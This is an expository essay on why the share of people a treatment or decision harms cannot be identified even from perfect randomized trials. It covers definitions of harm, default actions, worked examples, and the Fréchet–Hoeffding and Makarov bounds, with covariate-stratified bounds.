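# The non-identifiability of counterfactual harm: what data can show and what a harm constraint should do

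## What does it mean to say that an action harmed someone?

Under the counterfactual definition of harm, an action harms a person if they end up worse off than they would have been without it. The idea is old in ethics and in law, where courts ask what would have happened without the wrongful act. More recently, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have turned it into formulas, hoping to estimate how many people a drug, a job programme or an automated decision harms. Better measurement cannot fully solve the problem with these formulas, because one of the two outcomes they compare never happens.

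A doctor gives a drug to a patient with a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated, and the patient dies. Perhaps the disease would have killed this patient anyway, and the drug merely failed. Or perhaps the patient would have survived if the doctor had done nothing. The medical record looks the same either way. To decide whether the drug harmed the patient, someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

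### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers call the definition behind this question the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes it as the most widely accepted definition and gives it a statistical form. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states it precisely using possible worlds: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. "Closest" means most similar to the actual world, so to judge the drug we imagine a world as much like ours as possible in which the doctor withheld it. "Overall" means that all the consequences count together. A surgeon's incision is bad for the patient in one respect, but it is not an overall harm if the operation saves the patient's life.

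Other accounts of harm do not use a counterfactual. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses a temporal comparison, on which harm means being worse off than before, and non-comparative accounts, on which it means being badly off. Unruh defends the temporal comparison against counterexamples that had seemed to refute it. It still fits medicine poorly, because a patient with a progressive disease can be worse off after a year on a drug that slowed the decline. Non-comparative accounts have trouble explaining harm to people who remain well off. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The winner is still rich, but the thief has arguably harmed them.

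None of this has settled what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who reviewed attempts to explain it and found "a mess". Bradley thought the counterfactual account also faced fatal counterexamples, and one of them shows what the definition lacks.

### The default action

In Bradley's case, as Hanna retells it, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks him out of giving them and Batman keeps the clubs. Robin would have been better off with them, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because failing to benefit someone is not the same as harming them. Hanna accepts the conclusion, provided that Batman really would have given Robin the clubs, and adds that the harm is small.

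Richens and colleagues instead require whoever asks about harm to specify a default action, the alternative against which harm is measured. Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them, and she owes him nothing. The default is that she gives him none, so the harm is zero. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him, even though her behaviour is the same and Bob again ends up without clubs.

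Their medical cases work the same way. If clinical guidelines require a drug, the doctor gives nothing, and the patient dies, the natural default is giving the drug, so the doctor's inaction may well have harmed the patient. For a bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing, the default is doing nothing. The bystander failed to help, which may still be bad, but did no harm. In a third case, the doctor follows the guidelines and gives the drug, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The sensible default here is no treatment, even though nobody expected the doctor to withhold it, because the question is what the drug did. A default action is therefore a baseline, like the placebo in a trial, and not a judgment about what the doctor ought to have done. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it.

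People can disagree about which default to use. Beckers and colleagues, who use a default level of well-being instead of a default action, imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with a human reading, which would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. More data would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every fact about the scans and the survival rates. A figure for harm therefore means little without a stated default. For the patient who took the drug and died, the obvious default is no treatment.

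### Potential outcomes and the four kinds of person

Statisticians express the comparison in terms of potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it, where a value of 1 means recovery and 0 means death. The observed outcome is assumed to be the potential outcome under the action actually taken, an assumption called consistency. A treated patient's record therefore contains Y(1) but never Y(0). *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses the standard name for this gap, the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) points out that the effect on an individual patient is just as unobservable after the outcome as before the treatment.

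With two actions and two outcomes, only four combinations are possible, and every patient belongs to one of them.

| Kind of person | With the drug, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | none |
| Recovers only if treated | 1 | 0 | benefit |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 1 | harm |
| Recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | none |

The probability of harm, also called the harm rate, is the share of the population who recover only if untreated, P(Y(1) = 0, Y(0) = 1). Kallus calls it the fraction negatively affected. The probability of benefit is the share who recover only if treated, P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call these two groups the "harmed" and the "saved". They contrast this notion of harm with an interventionist one, on which a treatment is harmful if it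 lowers the expected outcome.

Many outcomes, such as months of life or money, come in degrees. For these, Richens and colleagues measure the amount of harm. They calculate how much better each person would have done under the default action than they actually did, count it as zero if the default would have been no better, and average over the population. When the only outcomes are recovery and death, valued at 1 and 0, this average is the probability of harm.

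The table assumes that each patient has a definite outcome under each action, including the one nobody took, but some philosophers doubt this. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* that if physical processes are chancy, as the best physical theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Wingårdh (2026) raises a related objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, arguing that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been.

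This worry affects the statistics less than the philosophy. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance remains even after every background factor is fixed, so a patient has some probability of recovering under each action rather than a fixed outcome. They prove that, without further assumptions, these models allow exactly the same joint distributions of actions and potential outcomes as models without such chance. The limits that data alone place on the probability of harm are therefore the same in both kinds of model. It is harder to say what a probability of harm means for a particular patient if chance is irreducible.

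### Before the action and after it

A regulator deciding whether to approve the drug wants to know how many people it will harm. The probability of harm among everyone who would take the drug answers that question. The dead patient's family, however, wants to know whether the drug caused this death. They already know that the patient took the drug and died, so the relevant group is only the treated patients who died.

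*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) uses the probability of necessity for the family's question. This is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. For a death after treatment, it is P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0), where A = 1 means that the patient took the drug and Y is the observed outcome. Watson and Beckers give the example of a smoker with cancer who wonders how likely it is that they would be free of it had they never smoked. The probability is 0 if the cancer would have developed anyway and 1 if it would not have developed without smoking.

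A worked example from Richens and colleagues shows that the answers to the regulator and to the family can differ a great deal. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations and background variables that determines every outcome under every action, and so every counterfactual. The background variables represent whatever else about a patient affects the outcome, and each has a probability distribution. The part of the model for this drug has two, robustness and allergy, which are independent of each other. Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they survive the disease untreated, and a fifth are allergic to the drug. Under the equations, an untreated patient recovers if robust, and a treated patient recovers if not allergic. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps the patient's background variables the same, switches the action, and solves the equations again.

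Multiplying the shares gives the four kinds of person:

- 40% are robust and not allergic, and recover either way.
- 40% are neither robust nor allergic, and recover only if treated.
- 10% are robust and allergic, and recover only if untreated.
- 10% are allergic and not robust, and die either way.

So the probability of benefit is 40% and the probability of harm is 10%. In this model only allergic patients die under treatment, so a patient who received the drug and died was allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, which means that the drug harmed half of the patients who died after taking it. The other half also died from the allergic reaction, but the disease would have killed them anyway. Whether the drug should count as the cause of those deaths is a puzzle that arises whenever an outcome has two possible causes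 like these.

### What data can settle

Richens and colleagues could calculate these numbers because they had written the equations themselves. A regulator has only data, and it matters whether the data are observational or experimental. Observational data record what people chose, or their doctors chose for them, and what happened next. Experimental data come from studies in which the investigator assigns the action, ideally at random.

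Observational and experimental data can point in opposite directions. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example in which 27% of the women who choose a drug survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. In a randomized trial of the same population, 49% of women survive with the drug and 21% without it, so the drug helps on average. It looks deadly in the observational data because many of the women who choose it are already at an advanced stage of the disease. This is an example of confounding, where something that influences who takes the action also influences the outcome. Random assignment removes this problem because it doesn't depend on how ill anyone is. The survival rates in the treated and control groups then estimate what the survival rate would be if everyone took the drug and if nobody did.

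Even a perfect trial leaves some questions unanswered. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Kallus explains the idea by supposing that the data are unlimited, so that every survival rate is exact. If several values of the quantity still fit those rates, it is not identifiable, and enrolling more patients will not help. The average effect of a drug is identifiable in a randomized trial because it is the difference between two survival rates, and the trial measures both. Tian and Pearl observe that the probability of necessity is not identifiable, even without confounding. Kallus proves that the probability of harm is not identifiable either, except in degenerate cases.

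The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of each. The first level, association, covers what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second, intervention, covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and the third, counterfactuals, covers whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. Observational data belong to the first level and randomized trials to the second. Each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data, according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), and in Pearl's framework a full answer to a counterfactual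 question requires a fully specified causal model. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recasts the levels in terms of potential outcomes. Some quantities depend only on marginal distributions, meaning how often people recover with the drug and how often they recover without it. Others depend on the joint distribution, meaning how the two outcomes pair up within the same person. The probability of harm and the probability of necessity both depend on that pairing, so they belong to the third level, one above randomized trials.

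## Why can even a perfect randomized trial not show how many people an action harms?

A randomized trial cannot show how many people an action harms, because very different pairings of the two potential outcomes can produce the same two recovery rates.

### Two treatments that no trial can tell apart

Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so the overall recovery rate is 80%. Treatment 2, the drug from their worked example, kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else, so its recovery rate is also 80%.

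Treatment 1 harms nobody, because it either cures a patient or has no effect. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those who are both robust and allergic. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1 for this reason. Yet trials comparing each treatment with no treatment would find the same recovery rates, 80% with treatment and 50% without.

Suppose a regulator knows only those two rates. Let h be the unknown share of patients whom the treatment harms. Half of all patients would recover untreated, including those the treatment harms, so 0.5 − h would recover either way. Since 80% recover with the treatment, it helps 0.8 − (0.5 − h) = 0.3 + h. The remaining 0.2 − h would not recover with or without it.

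| Kind of person | Share of patients | Treatment 1 (h = 0) | Treatment 2 (h = 0.1) | Largest possible harm (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.5 − h | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Recovers only if treated (helped) | 0.3 + h | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Recovers only if untreated (harmed) | h | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Recovers neither way | 0.2 − h | 20% | 10% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range describes a possible population. But h cancels out of the recovery rate in both groups. In the treated group, the people in the first two rows recover, so the rate is (0.5 − h) + (0.3 + h) = 0.8. In the control group, the people in the first and third rows recover, so the rate is (0.5 − h) + h = 0.5.

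A larger trial does not help. Whatever h is, a randomly chosen patient recovers with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.5 if not. Any set of trial records, however large, is therefore equally probable whether the treatment harms nobody or a fifth of patients. A statistical method that uses only these records would give each answer equally often in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both.

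The regulator does learn that the treatment helps more people than it harms, because the share helped minus the share harmed is always (0.3 + h) − h, or 30% of patients. But that 30% could come from helping 30% and harming nobody, or from helping 50% and harming 20%.

### Why randomization leaves the pairing free

Populations with different numbers of harmed people can have the same recovery rates. Suppose we replace one patient who would recover with or without the treatment and one who would recover in neither case with one patient whom the treatment helps and one whom it harms. In each pair, exactly one patient recovers if both are treated, and exactly one recovers if neither is. Every such swap therefore adds a harmed person to the population without changing either recovery rate.

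Random assignment makes the action independent of the patients' potential outcomes, so the trial gives the two marginal distributions, P(Y(1) = 1) and P(Y(0) = 1). The joint distribution consists of four shares that add up to one, which leaves three unknowns. The trial supplies only two equations for them, so one number remains free, labeled h in the table above.

Adding observational data is still not enough to determine how many people an action harms. Tian and Pearl set up this larger problem with eight unknown shares of the population, because they also track which action each person would choose. Experimental and observational data, plus the requirement that the shares add up to one, give only six independent equations.

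Koch and Imai (2026) generalize this count in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution*. With K actions and L possible outcomes, a trial can identify the joint distribution only if the population contains at most 1 + K(L − 1) kinds of person. For two actions and two outcomes the limit is three, but there are four kinds. For two actions and three outcomes, such as death, partial recovery and full recovery, the limit is five and there are nine kinds. If we assume that one of the original four kinds doesn't exist, for example because the treatment never harms anyone, the swap becomes impossible and the trial can identify the other three shares. But the trial results in the example are equally consistent with that assumption being true or false.

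Koch and Imai also prove that, without assumptions that rule out some kinds of people, a trial can identify the average of a quantity if and only if that quantity is a sum with a separate term for each potential outcome. The average effect qualifies because it averages Y(1) − Y(0). The probability of harm averages Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)), which equals 1 only for someone who would recover untreated and die if treated. That product can't be split into separate terms, so the trial can't identify the probability of harm.

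Analysts can estimate how many people an action harms if they assume that the outcomes a person would have with and without it are statistically independent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) make this assumption in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, for an invented example in which a judge can release people before trial or impose cash bail. About 83% would avoid rearrest if released and about 86% if given cash bail. Under independence, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. Without that assumption, the two rates are compatible with bail causing rearrest for anywhere from 0% to 14%.

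For the two treatments, independence gives a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Richens and colleagues start a more general proof from this case by showing that, for any set of recovery rates, there is a causal model with independent outcomes that fits them. They then add a small number to the share of each of the two groups whose outcomes are the same either way, and subtract it from the share of each of the two groups whose outcomes differ. This changes the harm but not the recovery rates. In the example, the number can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, so the probability of harm can be anything from 20% down to 0.

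Their lemma applies to outcomes that come in degrees, as well as to life and death, and to any number of actions. Under it, the harm from one action can change while the harm from all the others stays the same. The main condition is that neither of the two actions being compared has a worst outcome that is better than the other's best. Richens and colleagues build on the lemma to argue that an agent cannot reliably avoid harm if its objective depends only on actions and their outcomes.

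### The causal hierarchy theorem

The same gap exists for almost every causal model, according to the causal hierarchy theorem of the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues. The theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of question, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it in terms of whether a higher level "collapses" to a lower one. This happens for a given causal model if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If the counterfactual level collapsed to the intervention level, complete experimental data would answer every counterfactual question.

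According to the theorem, the models for which this happens have measure zero among all structural causal models. Roughly, a model drawn at random from a continuous range of possibilities would have zero probability of being one of them.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that in some models the third level does collapse to the second, although the second never collapses to the first without further assumptions. With two actions and two outcomes, these exceptions are the populations in which one of the recovery rates is exactly 0% or 100%. If everyone recovered with a drug, for instance, the drug could not have harmed anyone. The four shares in the table correspond to a point in a solid tetrahedron, and the exceptions lie along four of its edges, which have no volume.

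The theorem is easy to overstate. A level fails to collapse if even one question at that level cannot be answered, so other counterfactual questions may still be answerable. Either the example or the lemma shows that the probability of harm is not one of them, but the theorem alone does not. The theorem also covers all causal models, whereas researchers usually use background knowledge to rule some out.

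### Trying to observe both outcomes

A crossover trial gives each patient the treatment and the alternative, one after the other, but it still does not show what both would have done for the same patient on the same occasion. It cannot work for a fatal outcome, and it leaves harm uncertain even for headaches. Suppose each patient takes a pill for one headache and a placebo for another, and a tenth of them get relief only with the placebo. The pill may have prevented these patients from recovering, or the two headaches may have been different.

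Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, treat it as a fundamental constraint on experiments that a person can go through a particular causal process at most once. Even if an antidote could reverse a drug's effects, the patient might by then have developed a tolerance to the drug, so a second test on the same patient amounts to a test on a new one. A crossover trial can still yield a figure for harm, but only if we assume that nothing relevant changed between the two tests. Investigators can make that assumption more plausible by leaving time for the first drug to wear off.

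Studies of twins or matched pairs replace the missing outcome with someone else's, which can suggest harm where there is none. Treatment 1 harms nobody. Yet if we paired strangers and treated one of each pair, the treated one would die and the untreated one would recover in 10% of pairs, because a fifth of treated patients die and half of untreated patients recover. Counting these pairs as cases of harm would be wrong every time. Comparing twins would avoid this error if both twins always shared the robustness that lets a patient survive the disease. Twins may well be alike in this way, but we cannot confirm it from the recovery rates.

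Matching patients on measured traits, such as age and blood pressure, has the same weakness. It shows only how often people with those traits recover with and without the treatment. Koch and Imai's results apply within each group as they do in the whole population.

Computer simulations are an exception, as Richens and colleagues point out, because the programmer knows the background variables. A program can draw each simulated patient's robustness and allergy at random, record what happens with the drug, and then rerun the same draws without the drug. The share of patients who recover only in the second run is the probability of harm for the simulated population.

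That figure applies to real patients only if the program correctly pairs each patient's outcome under treatment with their outcome without it, and trial data cannot show whether it does. Suppose a program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each patient. Treated patients recover if their number is below 0.8, and untreated patients recover if it is below 0.5. Replaying the same draws under both actions shows no harm, because every number below 0.5 is also below 0.8. If untreated patients instead recover when their number is above 0.5, half of them still recover, but the treatment now harms the 20% of patients with numbers above 0.8, who recover only if untreated. If the program draws a separate number for each action, the treatment harms 10%. All three programs reproduce the trial results. The choice between them matters less when the program is the environment people care about, as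 in a video game, because it does not represent any outside population.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Experimenters can answer some counterfactual questions directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it through some sequence of actions on each person. Identifiability differs because it does not require sampling from the distribution itself.

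An ordinary randomized trial overrides people's own choices. In some settings, though, an investigator can ask patients which treatment they would choose and record their answers before assigning one at random. The data will then show how people who would have chosen the drug fare without it. How they fare without it is a counterfactual question because they would have taken the drug if left alone.

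Another of their examples is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors want to know whether it penalizes certain car colours directly, or only because cars of those colours tend to go faster. They recolour a blue car red in the video without changing its speed, then measure the direct effect of colour by comparing the system's outputs. This works only if the edited pixels carry all the information about colour that reaches the system.

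Neither method works for the probability of harm. Sampling from the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) would mean putting the same patient through the same biological process both with and without the drug, which Raghavan and Bareinboim's constraint rules out.

Combining results from several of these cleverer experiments cannot identify the probability of harm either. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that if researchers assume nothing about the form of the causal mechanisms, a counterfactual quantity is identifiable exactly when its distribution is realizable in principle. The joint distribution of a patient's two outcomes is not realizable, so no set of such experiments can identify it. The additional data can at most narrow the range of possible values for the probability of harm.

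### Counting the people harmed within one trial

Christy and Kowalski (2024) seem to contradict this in *Counting Defiers*. They argue that a trial contains some evidence about how many of its own participants the treatment harms. "Defiers" are people on whom an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect. Their method assumes that each participant's potential outcomes are fixed, that one person's assignment does not affect anyone else's outcome, and that all randomness comes from a known procedure for assigning people to groups.

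Their example is a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers to pay them if they quit. Two of these three quit, and so does one of the other three. The doctor worries that payment might put off someone who would have quit without it. If the quit rates in the two groups hold for all six patients, four would quit if paid and two if unpaid. The number of patients put off by payment could then be zero, one or two. There are 20 ways to choose three patients out of six, and the number of those ways that would give the observed result differs among the three possibilities.

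| Harmed by the payment | The other patients | Assignments that give the observed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 helped, 2 quit either way, 2 quit neither way | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 3 helped, 1 quits either way, 1 quits neither way | 6 of 20 |
| 2 | 4 helped | 12 of 20 |

Christy and Kowalski use maximum likelihood, which chooses the explanation that makes the observed data most probable. Here it implies that the payment would harm two of the six patients.

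This does not conflict with the proof, which concerns the population the participants come from. If an investigator draws participants at random from a very large population, the sample could contain many different mixtures of the four kinds of person. The differences in the table's last column cancel out when averaged over all those mixtures. Christy and Kowalski confirm that the evidence about a wider population weakens as that population grows and vanishes when it is infinite. A doctor who cares only about these six patients may still have some use for the evidence about them, but a regulator deciding about future patients usually does not.

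Christy and Kowalski call the evidence weak even for the participants themselves. They apply the method to a trial with 612 pregnant smokers, in which 23% quit when offered payment and 8% quit without the offer. They estimate that the payment harmed nobody, but the 95% credible range runs from 0 to 12% of participants. They also reanalyse an online experiment in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, and 43% when they had to opt in. They estimate that 18% would agree only if they had to opt in, with a range from 0 to 30%.

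In an early draft, *A Model of a Randomized Experiment*, Kowalski (2019) analysed PROWESS, a clinical trial in which a drug had reduced mortality. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug partly on that basis. Kowalski estimated that the drug killed two participants for every three it saved. Later work has superseded the draft, and the current paper uses the smoking and organ donation experiments instead.

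Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) prove in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* that the numbers of participants a treatment helps, harms or leaves unaffected are formally identifiable, because different mixtures would produce different patterns of results if investigators could randomize the same people repeatedly. But a trial randomizes its participants only once. The paper considers tests, with a 5% false-alarm rate, for whether a treatment helps some participants and harms others. Such a test may work against one exact mixture, but averaged over similar mixtures, its chance of detecting that the treatment does both is never above 12.6%. With 100 participants, at least five of them helped and at least five harmed, the limit is 5.06%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

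They also show that no trial result would change some possible prior beliefs about whether the treatment helps some people and harms others. Christy and Kowalski reply that such beliefs are very unusual, because they rule out many mixtures in advance. They add that weak evidence can still improve a decision. In samples of 200, their method scores 1.56 times as high as assuming that nobody is harmed, if every mixture is equally likely beforehand and only an exactly correct count earns credit.

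Chen and colleagues prove, however, that as a trial grows, the estimate moves to one end of the range that the two recovery rates allow, and that the rates alone determine which end. It approaches the smallest possible harm if both rates are above one half or both are below it, and the largest if one is above and the other below. This matches the two applications, since both quit rates were below half, while one organ donation rate was above half and the other below. For a treatment with an 80% recovery rate, the estimated harm would approach 20% of participants if 49% recovered untreated, and zero if 51% did.

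## How narrow a range can trial data give?

A trial cannot show how many people a treatment harms, but simple counting from the trial's two recovery rates gives a minimum and a maximum.

### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

Let p0 be the recovery rate without the treatment and p1 the recovery rate with it. The treatment harms people who would recover without it and die with it. A share p0 of the population would recover without it, and a share 1 − p1 would die with it. Everyone harmed is in both groups, so the probability of harm is at most the share in the smaller group, min(p0, 1 − p1).

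To find the minimum, keep the two groups as separate as possible. If their shares add up to one or less, they need not overlap and the harm can be zero. If the shares add up to more than one, the groups must overlap by at least the excess, which is p0 + (1 − p1) − 1, or p0 − p1. Together these give

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

These limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are sharp, meaning that some possible population reaches each one. Patients can be spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 so that those in the first p0 of the line would recover if untreated. Harm is then lowest if the patients who would recover if treated are those in the first p1 of the line, and highest if they are those in the last p1. Mixtures of these two populations produce every value in between.

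The share of people the treatment helps equals the share it harms plus p1 − p0, so the benefit lies between max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0). In the running example, with recovery rates of 50% and 80%, the harm again lies between 0 and 20%, and the benefit lies between 30% and 50%.

The width of the range, its maximum minus its minimum, equals the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1. The range is therefore narrow whenever either recovery rate is close to 0 or 100%. It is widest when both rates are 50%, as in an example from Kallus in which half of the users shown the old version of a website click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked on the old one from clicking and led all the others to click.

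Even a narrow range can cover very different numbers of harmed patients. If 98% of patients recover untreated and 99% recover with treatment, the treatment harms at most 1%. It might help 1% and harm nobody, or help 2% and harm 1%. If patients who don't recover die, treating a million people could cause anywhere from no deaths to 10,000.

A more serious weakness is that the minimum exceeds zero only when the treatment lowers the overall recovery rate, and regulators can usually reject such a treatment without knowing the minimum. If a treatment raises the overall recovery rate, the two rates alone cannot prove that it harms anyone.

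### What patients' characteristics add

Trials usually record facts about each patient before treatment, such as age or the stage of the disease. Statisticians call these covariates. Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used them to narrow the bounds on several related probabilities. They calculated the bounds separately for each kind of patient and then averaged the results. Kallus applies the same procedure to harm and proves that the resulting range is the narrowest the data allow. If p0(x) and p1(x) are the recovery rates among patients with characteristics x, then

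- the minimum harm is the average of max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)) over the population;
- the maximum harm is the average of min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x)).

Suppose the patients in the running example belong to two equal groups. In the first group, 90% recover without treatment and 70% with it. In the second, 10% recover without treatment and 90% with it.

| | Recover untreated | Recover if treated | Minimum harm | Maximum harm |
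|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Second group | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Average of the two groups' bounds | | | 10% | 20% |
| Bounds from the pooled rates | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The pooled rates are again 50% and 80%, which are compatible with no harm at all. But when the regulator calculates the bounds separately for each group, the same trial proves that the treatment harms at least 10% of patients. Pooling hid this harm because the large gain in the second group outweighed the loss in the first.

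The minimum therefore rises only if the treatment lowers the recovery rate in some groups and raises it in others. If it raises the rate in every group, the minimum stays at zero however finely the investigators divide the patients. The maximum falls only if p0(x) is smaller than 1 − p1(x) in some groups and larger in others. Here, p0(x) is larger in the first group and the two are equal in the second, so the maximum stays at 20%.

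Kuroki and Cai point out that the covariates only need to help predict recovery, and need not influence who receives the treatment. In a simulation with seven covariates, Kallus varied how well they predicted the outcome. When they predicted nothing, the range for harm was 0 to 50%, and as they became more predictive it shrank towards a single value of 25%. The range reaches a single value only if at least one of the two recovery rates is 0 or 100% in practically every group, and real covariates are seldom that informative.

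Even weak covariates can matter, however. Kallus reanalysed a French trial that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from a public or a private provider. The outcome was whether people found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might have approved the change, especially if it also saved money. The minimum harm from the switch was zero without covariates but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore have missed out on a job they would have found with private counselling.

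The data do not identify those people. Kallus suggests starting with the groups in which the average effect is negative, since the minimum harm comes entirely from them. In the two-group example, the regulator could approve the treatment for the second group only. The overall recovery rate would then rise from 80% to 90%, and harm compared with treating nobody would lie between 0 and 5%. In this case the regulator could reach the better policy without calculating any bounds, because treatment lowered the recovery rate in the first group.

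### Outcomes that come in degrees

Many outcomes, such as months of life or the cost of a loan, take more than two values. A treatment then harms everyone who does even slightly worse with it than without it. The limits on the share of people harmed are called Makarov bounds, and they come from applying the argument for two-valued outcomes at every possible threshold.

Take survival time, and choose a threshold of t months. Let F1(t) be the share of patients who die by month t if treated and F0(t) the share who die by then if untreated. If F1(t) is larger, at least F1(t) − F0(t) of patients would outlive the threshold untreated but not if treated, and the treatment harms all of them. If F0(t) is larger, at least F0(t) − F1(t) would outlive it only with the treatment, so it cannot harm them. Choosing the most informative threshold for each end gives

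- minimum harm: the largest value of F1(t) − F0(t), or zero if that is never positive;
- maximum harm: one minus the largest value of F0(t) − F1(t), or one if that is never positive.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives the bounds in this form, which ignores ties between the two outcomes. It also explains that investigators should calculate the bounds within groups of similar patients before averaging, as with two outcomes.

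Makarov bounds are often wide because even very small losses count as harm and a few large gains can hide them. Suppose 100 patients would live for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 months without a drug. The drug shortens each patient's life by one month, except that the patient who would have lived for one month lives for 100. It harms 99 of the 100 patients, but the distribution of survival times is the same with and without the drug, so a trial could not distinguish it from a drug that does nothing.

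Even a clear average improvement may not narrow the range much. If a treatment shifts a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes upwards by half a standard deviation, the two curves are never more than about 20 percentage points apart, so the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. A shift of two standard deviations, which would be enormous for most treatments, still leaves a range of 0 to 32%.

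*Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) reanalyses a trial of 500 stroke patients who received either usual care or usual care plus a treatment delivered through an artery. Doctors rated each patient's disability after 90 days on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Under usual care, 35.6% of patients scored 3 or lower, compared with 51.1% with the treatment, so at least 15.5% benefited. The upper bound on the share who benefited was 79%.

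Ties matter on a scale with so few levels, and they reduce the maximum harm. Under usual care, 64.4% of patients scored 4 or worse. With the treatment, only 26.6% scored worse than 4. At least 37.8% of patients would therefore score 4 or worse under usual care and 4 or better with the treatment. The treatment does not harm these patients, so the share it harms is between zero and 62.2%.

The range for harm depends heavily on how finely the outcome is measured. If the outcome is only whether the stroke patients survive, the survival rates of 77.9% and 79.0% give a range of 0 to 21%. On the full scale, the range is 0 to 62%, because harm then includes moving from slight to moderate disability as well as dying. A figure for harm therefore needs a stated outcome scale as well as a stated default action.

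*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) used Makarov bounds to study a trial with around 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. Some borrowers had to repay in monthly instalments, with a fee for paying late, while others could pay whenever they liked. Compulsory instalments reduced the average cost of borrowing by 19%, and the bounds show that they reduced costs for at least 28% of borrowers. Only 11% of borrowers chose instalments when given the option, so many who would have turned them down stood to gain.

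DiTraglia and colleagues also estimated average effects for borrowers with different characteristics, and found that only 1% had characteristics for which the estimated effect was unfavourable. But a group can gain on average while many of its members lose, so more than 1% of borrowers could lose money because of instalments.

### Several treatments at once

A doctor choosing among three drugs may want to know how many patients would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) describes an invented trial with 300 patients on each drug. The outcome is good for 77% of patients on the first drug, poor for 90% on the second and moderate for 74.3% on the third.

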